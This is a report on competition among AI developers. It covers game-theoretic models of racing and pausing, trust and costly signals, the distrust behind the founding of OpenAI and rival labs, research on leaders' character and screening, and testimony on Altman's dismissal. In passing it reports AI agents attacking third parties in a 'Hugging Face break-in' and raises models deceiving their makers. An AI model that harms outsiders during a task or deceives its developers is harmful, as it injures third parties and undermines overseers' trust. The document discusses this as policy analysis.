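- In Safe Harmony, both pause, because catastrophe frightens them more than defeat.
- In Preemption, both race, because defeat frightens them more than catastrophe.
- In Trust, each prefers to pause if the other does, and to race if the other does.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.

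The Trust world is the one in which distrust does the damage. Take two equally capable states, with *W* at 1, σ at 0.1 and *C* at 3. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time. The formula gives each state these payoffs:

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state pauses** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **The state races** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Both states do best if both pause. But a state that pauses while its rival races gets the worst result in the table, since it will probably lose and could still suffer a catastrophe the rival causes. A state should therefore pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause too. Two states that put that chance at 40% will race, even if they have misjudged each other and both would gladly have paused.

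The more they fear the technology, the less they need to trust each other. If *C* is 2, each has to be 79% confident that the other will pause, but if *C* is 6, 13% is enough. They always race if *C* is below about 1.6 and always pause if it is above about 8.9, regardless of trust. The claim about distrust therefore applies only between those values, and governments and companies may or may not be in that range now. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite opinion polls, open letters and new safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024.

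Trust would not help in the Subversion world, where the other numbers are the same but one state has a lead big enough to win 95% of the time if both do the same thing. The laggard raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18% by racing alone, which is worth the risk to it even if it is certain that the leader will pause. Aditya Sinha, a columnist for The New Indian Express, thinks Amodei's call to slow down assumes this situation, because it asks the United States to pace itself while using export controls to keep China behind. Sinha objects that a laggard stops when it fears catastrophe, and that cutting its supply of chips doesn't create that fear. He is right about the model, in which a wider gap makes the laggard harder to persuade. Amodei's plan still has some merit, because with these numbers the chance of catastrophe is 2.7% in the Subversion world, compared with 15% if both states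 race.

### Races that last for years

In both of these models everyone chooses once, but real companies watch each other for years and can respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research improves at a steady but slower pace. If the better company's system gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies care only about profit.

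If the danger is low, companies race. If it is high, a company gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. In between, two outcomes are stable, both companies racing or both slowing down, and which one occurs depends on what each expects of the other. In one of the paper's examples, a company with a small lead earns 0.3448 times its initial rate of profit by racing. If it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396, about 1.5% less. By the paper's formula, two companies that start level and can rely on each other to keep pace with safety research earn 0.4 each, about 16% more than the leader earns by racing.

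A threat can keep both companies pacing themselves even if neither is honest or cares about the public. If either one speeds up, both race from then on. This threat is credible as long as the danger is below the upper cutoff, and it works whenever permanent pacing is worth more to both companies than permanent racing. But each company needs to see what the other is doing, and companies use their best models internally before anyone outside hears of them. The longer that delay, the bigger the lead a company can build by cheating before its rival reacts. In the middle range of danger, a long enough delay makes the arrangement collapse.

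Fudenberg and Koh conclude that openness about internal models helps, while Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals is dangerous. Both can be right, because a company that learns its rival is close can only cut corners in a race that allows one choice, but in a long race it can also punish a rival that cheats. Developers keep competing after each release, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the industry on this point. But if a developer came to believe that the next system would decide the race permanently, Armstrong and colleagues' model would start to fit.

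In *Racing to Ruin* the same two economists study trust directly. Each company thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop, whatever the danger. Trust here means only believing that the rival will stop when stopping is in its own interest. If both companies think the other is likely to be a crazy type, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to ruin. If trust is high, the chance that two sane companies race forever is tiny. Better monitoring can backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because a company that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

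These models assume that people calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put pairs of volunteers in a simplified race and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

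The experimenters had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, and that people more willing to take risks would choose the unsafe option more often. The data supported neither prediction. In a later exploratory analysis, they found that players tended to choose the unsafe option when their opponent had just done so and when they were falling behind. This suggests that the situation mattered more than personality, although players who began with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later, which may reflect a lasting personal tendency. A new experiment is needed to confirm these patterns. The volunteers also risked only a setback to themselves, whereas a disaster caused by an AI developer would harm everyone.

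### Why promises are cheap

Competitors could try to clear up mistaken suspicions by talking. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty when it is false. Cheap talk can still be useful when the speaker has no reason to lie. If two friends want to meet and one says she is going to the café on the corner, the other can believe her.

A promise to pause is harder to believe. In the payoff table for the Trust world, a state that intends to race gets 0.33 if its rival pauses and −0.03 if its rival races. It therefore wants its rival to pause just as much as an honest state does, and has good reason to say "we will pause if you will". Since both kinds of state would say this, the rival learns very little from hearing it.

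Sinha made a similar complaint when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call within 48 hours. None of them named a rate of progress he would accept, and Sinha wrote that the endorsements "cost nothing". This judgment is slightly too harsh, because journalists and legislators can quote a public endorsement back at a chief executive who later races. But being quoted this way would hurt him little compared with losing the lead in AI.

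A costly signal is an act that burdens insincere people more than sincere ones, enough to deter the insincere. A million-dollar gift to safety research costs an honest company and a dishonest one the same amount, so it shows little about a company's honesty. Admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems and records, is a stronger signal. A company that is keeping its promises loses some time and privacy, while one that is secretly racing would probably get caught. A company's willingness to admit evaluators is therefore real evidence that it is keeping its promises, provided that they can see everything that matters and are free to report it.

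Even a promise that nobody can enforce may hold if the company will need people to believe it again. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that a company which breaks a promise loses 1 unit in every later period, because regulators watch it more closely and good researchers go elsewhere. It values each period at 0.9 times the one before. Its total loss is

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9,

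so it will keep the promise unless it can gain more than 9 by breaking it.

Now suppose there is also a 50% chance in each period that the race ends, after which the winner no longer needs anyone's good opinion. Each period is then worth only 0.45 times the one before, and the loss from breaking the promise shrinks to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.8. A gain of 3 units would now be more than enough to make the company break its promise, though it would not have been in the first case, even with the same promise, company and leader. Secrecy also weakens the incentive to keep the promise. If outsiders have only an even chance of ever learning about the breach, the expected loss in the first case falls from 9 to 4.5.

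The example shows where a leader's honesty would count. Imagine a chief executive who minds breaking her word as much as she would mind losing 3 units. With a long future ahead, she keeps promises worth up to 12 instead of 9, which will seldom make a difference. When the race may be about to end, she keeps promises worth up to 3.8 instead of 0.8. Her record from calmer years may tell us little about this, since a dishonest person would have kept most of the same promises. (Developers have rewritten some of their safety promises while competition was intense, but they may have had other reasons for doing so.)

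### Founding a rival because you distrust the leader

Models of races usually take the number of competitors as given. In the history of AI, distrust has helped to increase it.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles correspondence made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies. Google had bought Hassabis's company DeepMind in 2014. OpenAI began in December 2015. In 2016 Musk complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

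Within two years, the founders were worried about one another. They had decided that OpenAI needed a company that could raise billions, and Musk wanted to run it. On 20 September 2017, two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote in an email to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (OpenAI, 2024, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*). Musk had said he didn't want such control, they wrote, but the negotiation had shown them that it was extremely important to him. They said OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

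Musk had already offered a reassurance in an email a week earlier, saying that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He had in mind a board of perhaps sixteen people, on which he would have 25% of the influence, and wrote that if everyone else they had asked to join was against them, "we should probably lose". Sutskever and Brockman were not satisfied with a promise about what he would do later. Musk had also argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they replied that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. As in the reputation example, the threat that keeps a partner honest weakens just when the prize is close.

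Musk answered within minutes that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with the non-profit. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the same dispute from the court record. Musk claims that his co-founders "secretly had other plans", a phrase from a court filing that OpenAI quotes and disputes in *The truth Elon left out*. OpenAI replies that Musk never truly treated it as an independent non-profit.

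In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman praised Altman as a counterbalance to Musk, but told him they could not fully trust his judgements and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. In his one-line published reply, Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Two days later, according to notes by Musk's associate Shivon Zilis, quoted in Transformer, Altman said he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman.

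The founders wrote these emails in private, years before the lawsuit, so the emails are fairly good evidence of what they feared, but not that the fears were justified. The September email gives no example of anything Hassabis had done, and he has since said that he would probably favour a pause if everyone joined it. The writers also had money at stake, as they admitted, and OpenAI chose which emails to put on its page.

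Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to take some people you trust and pursue your own. By that account, Anthropic exists because its founders disagreed with OpenAI about how to build AI carefully and doubted they could settle the disagreement from within.

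In March 2023, Musk started xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In April, he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he wanted to offer a "third option" to OpenAI and Google. A sincere person in the Trust world would also act this way if he wanted everyone to pause but did not expect them to, although it may look hypocritical.

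Yudkowsky and Soares report similar stories in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that rates Hassabis above his rivals. They write that some people, whom they don't name, said they were so scared of him that they had no choice but to found their own companies and get there first.

Each founder may have had a reasonable motive, but together they turned a field with one clear leader into a crowded race. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas suggest that this raised the risk of an accident. However, a lone team is perfectly safe in their model only because the model leaves out the danger the founders feared, that the winner would misuse its power. In effect, the founders accepted a greater risk of accident to reduce the risk of a dictatorship. If Hassabis was trustworthy, they made the world more dangerous for little benefit.

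### Whether rivalry can reward safety

Amodei defends Anthropic's part in the competition as a "race to the top". He argues that when a company takes safety seriously and still succeeds, other companies copy it, either because they are persuaded or because they don't want to look less responsible. He gave Fridman the example of research into how neural networks work internally, which Anthropic pursued when it had no obvious commercial use and which other companies then took up. In his view, Anthropic loses its advantage when others copy it, but the whole industry becomes safer.

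Brockman had made much the same argument to Musk in January 2018. He wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that it should keep other developers honest and open by setting an example. He added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world "in a down-to-the-wire race". The argument evidently appeals to people who are about to expand a company, which is a reason to ask when it would be true.

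Armstrong and colleagues' model can represent a race to the top with one change. Suppose that customers and recruits reward safety, whether or not a team wins. A team that takes every precaution gains a bonus worth a quarter as much as a successful AI, and a less careful team gains proportionately less. For two teams with an enmity of 1, no knowledge of capabilities and µ at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 25%. If the bonus is worth half as much as a successful AI, the teams take every precaution and the risk disappears. A race to the top is therefore possible without anyone being virtuous.

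Competition encourages safety only if developers are rewarded for actual safety. Customers can tell whether a chatbot insults them, but they can't easily tell whether it would deceive its makers under pressure. If they can judge only by published policies and how polite the chatbot is, companies will compete on those. Some dangers also don't affect the customer. Sinha points out that in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents attacked third parties. A customer who is happy with the product has no reason to switch to a rival because someone else was harmed.

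Rivals can also expose each other's failures. They have the expertise to spot a misleading claim and a motive to publicise it, though that motive also makes their accusations harder to trust. For example, the 2017 emails, which show what OpenAI's founders thought of one another, became public because two competitors ended up in court. But the emails came out years after the decisions they concern, and a developer's failure might cause a catastrophe before its rivals could expose it.

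### Which assumptions fit the industry

Several of the models' assumptions are accurate. Safety work takes time and computing power that a company could spend on getting ahead, and developers have internal AI models that their rivals can't see. Several leaders have also said that they would rather slow down together. That fits the Trust world, but someone in the Preemption world would also say it if he wanted his rivals to stop.

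The model of a single race with one winner fits the AI industry less well, because several developers sell comparable systems and the lead has changed hands more than once. Models in which companies compete repeatedly fit better, and in those models promises are easier to sustain. But there are more than two developers, and an arrangement among several fails if any one of them refuses. Such an arrangement would also be legally difficult because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei has asked for an exemption.

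The models probably overstate how much a company fears disaster. In all of them, a catastrophe wipes out the company that causes it. Human extinction would do that, but if a smaller disaster killed thousands of people outside the company, the company might survive with a fine and a year of poor results. A company that expects to survive will take more risks than these models predict.

Most of the models also assume that everyone agrees on how great the danger is, but developers don't. In the example of two equal states in the Trust world, one leader might think a catastrophe would be only 1.5 times as bad as a safe win is good. He would race whatever his rival did. The other leader, who puts the figure at 3, would know this and have to race too. If someone who shared the second leader's view replaced the first, both states could pause, even though their technology and the prize for winning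 hadn't changed.

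## Studies of leaders and power outside AI

Economists have run something close to the replacement test on heads of state. Ordinary changes of leader don't work for this, because voters tend to keep a president during a boom and coups are rarer when growth is high. If the economy improves under a new leader, he may have had nothing to do with it. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) therefore studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Nobody chose the timing of these deaths, and they left the country's laws, neighbours and resources as they were.

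### Heads of state

Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They studied 57 leaders' deaths, excluding assassinations and cases with too little data. For each death, they compared growth in income per person in the five years before and the five years after.

Some of the changes were dramatic. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after he died. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. But growth jumps about for all sorts of reasons, and in many of the 57 cases not much happened. The useful question is whether growth changed more around these deaths than it normally does. Let *J* be the variance of the changes around deaths, divided by the variance to expect if leaders made no difference. If each leader's quality is unrelated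 to that of the last, then

J = 1 + Tθ²/σ².

Here *T* is the number of years on each side of the death, σ is the standard deviation of annual growth, and θ is the effect on annual growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better. Jones and Olken found a *J* of 1.312. With *T* at 5 and σ at 6 percentage points, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make an economy roughly 16% larger after a decade than it would otherwise have been. When they pretended that the leaders had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

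The effect came from autocrats, for whom *J* was 1.621, which puts θ at 2.1 points a year. The effect was strongest where the autocrat faced no political parties or legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect, but this finding is less certain than the one for autocrats. The sample included only 22 democratic leaders, and one of the two statistical tests did detect an effect when Jones and Olken used other organisations' lists of democracies.

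A later study, *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009), compares countries whose leaders were assassinated with countries whose leaders survived an attempt. The comparison is fair because small accidents often decide whether an assassin succeeds. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall minutes before a bomb exploded near the spot where he had been speaking. Using attempts from 1875 to 2004, Jones and Olken found that the assassination of an autocrat made a country 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year, and that such moves tended to last.

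Neither result is about catastrophe, and the evidence on war is weaker. In the 2005 study, Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but they warned that wars are too rare for a sample of this size to settle the matter. In the 2009 study, they found that assassinations affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts. There is good evidence that changing an autocrat changes a country's economy and constitution, but rather little evidence that it changes the number of wars.

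The importance of constraints does carry over to AI. Zuckerberg, with his extra votes, is more like an autocrat without a legislature than Hassabis is, so other things being equal, Zuckerberg's character should have more influence on what his company does. If AI frees leaders from their dependence on other people, as the argument about coups supposes, more of them will come to resemble the autocrats in the sample.

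The method also cannot detect the influence of leaders unless successive leaders differ, as Jones and Olken point out. If the same investors always chose the same sort of chief executive, each one might have enormous influence, yet replacing him would change nothing. This limitation matters for AI because a more trustworthy leader can make a difference only if somebody wants to appoint one.

It is also hard to tell afterwards which leaders were good. Easterly and Pennings calculate in *Shrinking dictators* that even if leaders affect growth, average growth during a leader's time in office reveals very little about that leader's contribution, particularly in autocracies, where growth is more erratic. If so, a few years without a disaster are also a poor basis for judging the head of an AI company.

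### Company executives

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) studied Danish companies whose chief executives spent time in hospital, and found that profits fell while they were away. The hospitalisation of other senior managers had no similar effect. This is good evidence that chief executives affect profits, but the study only compares having a chief executive present with having one absent, so it doesn't show what difference a better one would make. Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed managers from one company to another, which comes closer to testing the effect of replacing a manager. They found that investment and financing policy varied with the manager, but a board may hire a manager because it already wants the policies he is known for.

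A study of honesty is more useful for this report's question than a study of profits. In *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2012) ran background checks on the chief executives of 109 American companies that had committed accounting fraud and 109 similar companies that had not. They looked for any legal violation, from speeding tickets and drunk driving to domestic violence. At the fraudulent companies, 20% of chief executives had a record, compared with 4.5% at the others. Twelve chief executives had committed serious offences, and all twelve ran fraudulent companies.

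In the matched sample, a company whose chief executive had a record was about 120% more likely to commit fraud in the following year. The regulator was 647% more likely, or about seven and a half times as likely, to name the chief executive as a perpetrator.

Companies with lax standards may simply hire lax people, so Davidson and his co-authors took 75 of the fraudulent companies and compared each one's chief executive with its finance chief. An executive with a record was still 42% more likely to be named in the fraud than one without, or 25% more likely after they dropped the companies where the regulator named neither. Because the two executives worked for the same shareholders under the same rules, this is some of the best evidence that character makes a difference of its own, although their jobs differ.

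The finding is much less useful for picking out individuals. A record was about 4.4 times as common among the chief executives of fraudulent companies (20%) as among the others (4.5%). If 1% of chief executives will preside over a fraud, learning that one of them has a record raises the probability for him to about 4.3%, so he will very probably never do it. A clean record offers little reassurance, because it lowers the probability only to about 0.8%, and 80% of the chief executives of the fraudulent companies had one.

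The same study also found that executives who owned expensive cars, boats and houses were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but their subordinates were, and their companies made more unintentional errors in their accounts. The likelihood of fraud rose by about 6% for each year that a big spender stayed in charge and fell by about 6% a year under a frugal executive. Davidson and colleagues think frugal executives keep tighter control of their companies. They found that under big spenders, boards monitored less closely and executives' pay gave them more reason to inflate the results.

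This bears on the accident claim, because a leader who has never lied may still run a company where other people do. The sample may be biased, because it includes only fraud that the regulator caught, and regulators may look harder at some kinds of executive than at others. An article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership describes a decade of follow-up work in which materialism and rule-breaking were also associated with suspicious trading and excessive risk-taking. But inflating a balance sheet is very different from concealing a safety test, and nobody in these studies had to choose between money and other people's lives.

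### Whether harmful people reach the top

A typical dishonest executive might be less of a worry than a very unusual one. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that some of the worst catastrophes in history had leaders with extreme personalities. They use a set of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends.
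- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a craving for admiration.
- Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy or guilt.
- Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

Everyone has these traits to some degree, and they tend to go together. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" to mean people at the far end of the scale, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They think such people try harder than others to gain power and may be better at getting it. With advanced AI, a malevolent leader would be more likely to ignore warning signs, to make threats and carry them out, and to set up a permanent dictatorship. A sadist in that position could also cause suffering for its own sake, a danger that an ordinary greedy executive does not pose.

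Althaus and Baumann acknowledge weaknesses in this argument. Historians may see dark traits in Stalin because they know what he did, and overlook the same traits in leaders who did good. Political instability or extreme ideologies may explain the atrocities better than anyone's personality. They reply that some people with nearly absolute power, such as Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, used it far less destructively, so the leader's personality must matter to some extent. That reply is fair but rests on a handful of chosen examples, and Gorbachev's Soviet Union was in a very different state from Stalin's. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider risks "fairly weak".

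The argument's claim that such people are more common at the top can be tested. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined results from 92 samples of people measured for psychopathic tendencies. People with more of these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they had. The tendencies gave men a small advantage in becoming leaders but gave women none, and women who had them were rated as less effective leaders. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths". According to the paper's abstract, reprinted by Medical Brief, concern about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown".

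Other studies support the same conclusion. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of 3,388 people with particular attention to leadership, found mostly small associations with those traits. In *No Regard for Those Who Need It*, supervisors answered questions about their own psychopathic traits, and their subordinates rated how selfishly the supervisors behaved. The correlation was 0.24, so differences in the traits accounted for about 6% of the differences in behaviour. The meta-analysis *Narcissism and Leadership* found that narcissism helps people become leaders, apparently because narcissists tend to be extraverted, but doesn't make them better at leading.

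This doesn't really refute Althaus and Baumann, because a weak correlation across a whole population can have a large effect at its extremes. Suppose the correlation between a dark trait and the traits that get people promoted is only 0.1, and that both follow a bell curve. Among the 1% of people who rise highest, about 1.9% would then be in the top 1% for the dark trait, nearly twice the usual share. Among those who reach a post that one person in a million gets, the share would be about 3.3%. These figures are an illustration and depend heavily on the shape of the curves, which nobody has measured at such extremes. In this example, extreme cases are several times as common at the very top even though the correlation is weak, but the great majority of people there would still not be extreme cases.

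These studies also provide little evidence about rare acts. If researchers watched 300 managers and none of them did anything catastrophic, the true rate could still be as high as one in a hundred. Most managers never have the chance to do something catastrophic. A survey of an office bully's subordinates can't be used to determine whether he might do terrible things with access to a frontier AI system or just continue bullying people at work.

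Clever people can also lie on questionnaires. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are those with good self-control, who never end up in prison or a psychiatrist's office and so rarely enter the research. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms say, based on the data, that organisations are failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies. But they also found signs that moderate boldness helps a leader make hard decisions. It might, for example, help a chief executive halt a profitable release.

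### Whether power changes people

All of this treats character as something a leader brings to the job. Lord Acton thought the job could change it, writing that "power tends to corrupt". If he was right, replacing a bad controller with a good one might help for only a few years.

Bendahan and colleagues (2015) tested how power affects leaders in two experiments with real money. Some volunteers were made leaders and decided how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could choose options that paid them more but reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 people, leaders who scored high on honesty chose them less often at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on.

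DeCelles and colleagues (2012) reached a more hopeful conclusion. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, they measured how central being a moral person was to each participant's self-image. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour among people for whom being moral mattered little, and with less among those for whom it mattered a lot.

This disagreement matters for the replacement test. If power corrupts honest and dishonest people alike, the gap between two candidates narrows once they are in office, and limiting their power would be a better use of effort. If DeCelles and colleagues are right, power widens the gap, and choosing the right person matters more for a controller of AI than for almost anyone else. Neither study can settle this, because the sums at stake were small and the experimenters put volunteers in charge for only an afternoon, whereas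 real leaders may have spent twenty years fighting for their positions.

Psychologists who study power also have reason to be careful with striking results from single, small experiments. In 2010 Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" for two minutes raised people's testosterone and made them more willing to gamble. When Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with about five times as many people, those who held the pose said they felt more powerful, but neither their hormones nor their gambling changed. Both experiments tested posture, so they don't bear directly on corruption.

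Records of real leaders give Acton only partial support. If power steadily corrupted heads of state, economic growth should pick up more after the death of a long-serving ruler, but Jones and Olken found that length of tenure did not predict the change in growth. In the accounting study, companies did get worse over time under big spenders, but they improved under frugal leaders. That looks more like DeCelles and colleagues' view that time in power brings out the character a leader already had.

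### Screening for trustworthiness

The US military has tried to screen people for trustworthiness since the 1960s. Its Personnel Reliability Program covers those who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. Before anyone starts such a job, investigators look into their background, a medical officer reviews their health records and their commander interviews them. Their colleagues and superiors must then report anything worrying, such as heavy drinking, debt or a sudden change of mood. In the mid-1970s the programme covered well over 100,000 people and removed about 5,000 (4%) of them a year, for reasons that included drug use, negligence and mental illness.

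Those figures show that commanders were willing to use the programme. It is harder to tell whether the programme prevented anything, because nobody knows what the people it removed would have done, and most were probably no danger to the world. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that dozens of missile officers at a base in Montana had been involved in cheating on their proficiency tests, though the programme had certified them all as reliable. The military has never relied on screening alone. Its two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, however reliable they seem.

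Michael Watkins, a professor at the Swiss business school IMD, thinks AI executives should face something similar. He wrote IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023) in the week that OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Altman. In it, he argued that traits such as overconfidence and narcissism may help at an ordinary technology company but are too dangerous in people who control a potential weapon of mass destruction. He would bar leaders who make "dark decisions" from working at AI companies. He included a sample test to illustrate the criteria, but he said the test is not a real instrument.

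The sample test shows how hard the assessment would be. Its questions include whether people are risk-takers and whether they seldom think about how their actions affect others, and any ambitious executive would know what to answer. It also marks people down for worrying a lot about making mistakes, though that might be a virtue in someone about to release a powerful AI system. Watkins says trained psychologists would do the assessing in practice, which would help with the first problem but not obviously with the second.

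A deeper difficulty is that the nuclear programme screens subordinates but not the president, who alone can order a launch. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off missile duty. A similar scheme for AI would fit the engineers who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, much better than it would fit Altman or Amodei. It might be well worth having for engineers, since a thief or saboteur on the staff could do great damage. But a chief executive could also use it as a respectable way to get rid of someone who asked a question like Hering's.

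Screening the executives themselves would require someone above them with the authority to reject them. Boards could screen executives when hiring them, but a founder is usually in charge before the company has an effective board. A government could screen them through licensing, and Althaus and Baumann compare their own proposal to a top-secret security clearance, for which investigators interview a person's former spouses, colleagues and neighbours. They also warn that a government might label its opponents psychopaths. An official who could disqualify the head of any AI company would also need oversight.

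Althaus and Baumann hope that scientists will one day develop a test of malevolence that nobody can fake, perhaps using brain scans. Until then, the most practical of their suggestions is to ask a person's former colleagues what that person is like. They admit that a skilled manipulator will have charmed some of these colleagues, and others may hold grudges. But colleagues may have seen misconduct, such as hiding a bad result, that a questionnaire would not detect.

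## Sworn testimony about OpenAI's leadership

At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, several of Sam Altman's former colleagues testified about whether he had told the truth. Their testimony, an earlier deposition and OpenAI's own announcements make this the best-documented dispute about the honesty of anyone who runs a frontier AI developer.

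An oath makes lying riskier, because perjury is a crime and the other side's lawyers can challenge every answer. But a witness can still sincerely swear to something false, for example when he repeats what a colleague told him, which is hearsay.

### The dismissal and the return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no example. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

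Altman was back in less than a week. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman resigned in protest, Microsoft offered him and Altman a new research team to lead, and about 700 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever himself signed the letter calling for Altman's return. The board agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed on.

When Altman said that the world shouldn't trust him, he cited the board's power to fire him as one of the safeguards. The directors fired him, then found that they could keep him out only by risking the company. Sutskever described this dilemma in an October 2025 deposition, which is sworn questioning by lawyers before a trial. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission.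 Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and he disagreed with her.

These events are evidence that a formal check can fail in practice, but they reveal less about Altman's character. Any chief executive would have been hard to remove if the staff and the largest investor wanted to keep them, though it may take an unusual person to win that much loyalty.

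### The law firm's review

Two of the directors who joined after Altman's return, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a committee to oversee an investigation. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, according to a December update from OpenAI (2023). The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews.

In March 2024 OpenAI announced WilmerHale's findings. The firm found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had the right to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full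 confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined it.

This isn't an acquittal, because the published findings don't include a judgment on whether Altman had misled anyone, and conduct that doesn't oblige a board to fire someone might still include some dishonesty. WilmerHale concluded that the board's November announcement accurately described the directors' decision and their reasons for it. That means the directors sincerely thought he had been less than candid, but it doesn't establish whether they were right.

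OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI released only a summary and kept the report private, so outsiders can't see which of Altman's statements the lawyers checked. The people who commissioned the review also ran the company it concerned and had an interest in ending the matter quietly. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. In Altman's favour, D'Angelo, who had helped to dismiss him, was still on the board when it declared its confidence in Altman.

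### Sutskever's memo

Before Altman's dismissal, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about him at the request of the independent directors. Sutskever opened it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked in the deposition what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever replied, "Termination."

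He had sent the memo to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo in a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with him.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then asked how he knew what he had written. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati, and for several accusations she was his only source.

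| Accusation in the memo | How Sutskever knew | Witness he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run | He was one of the two people Altman told | Not applicable |
| Altman lied to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about a safety review | Murati | Kwon |
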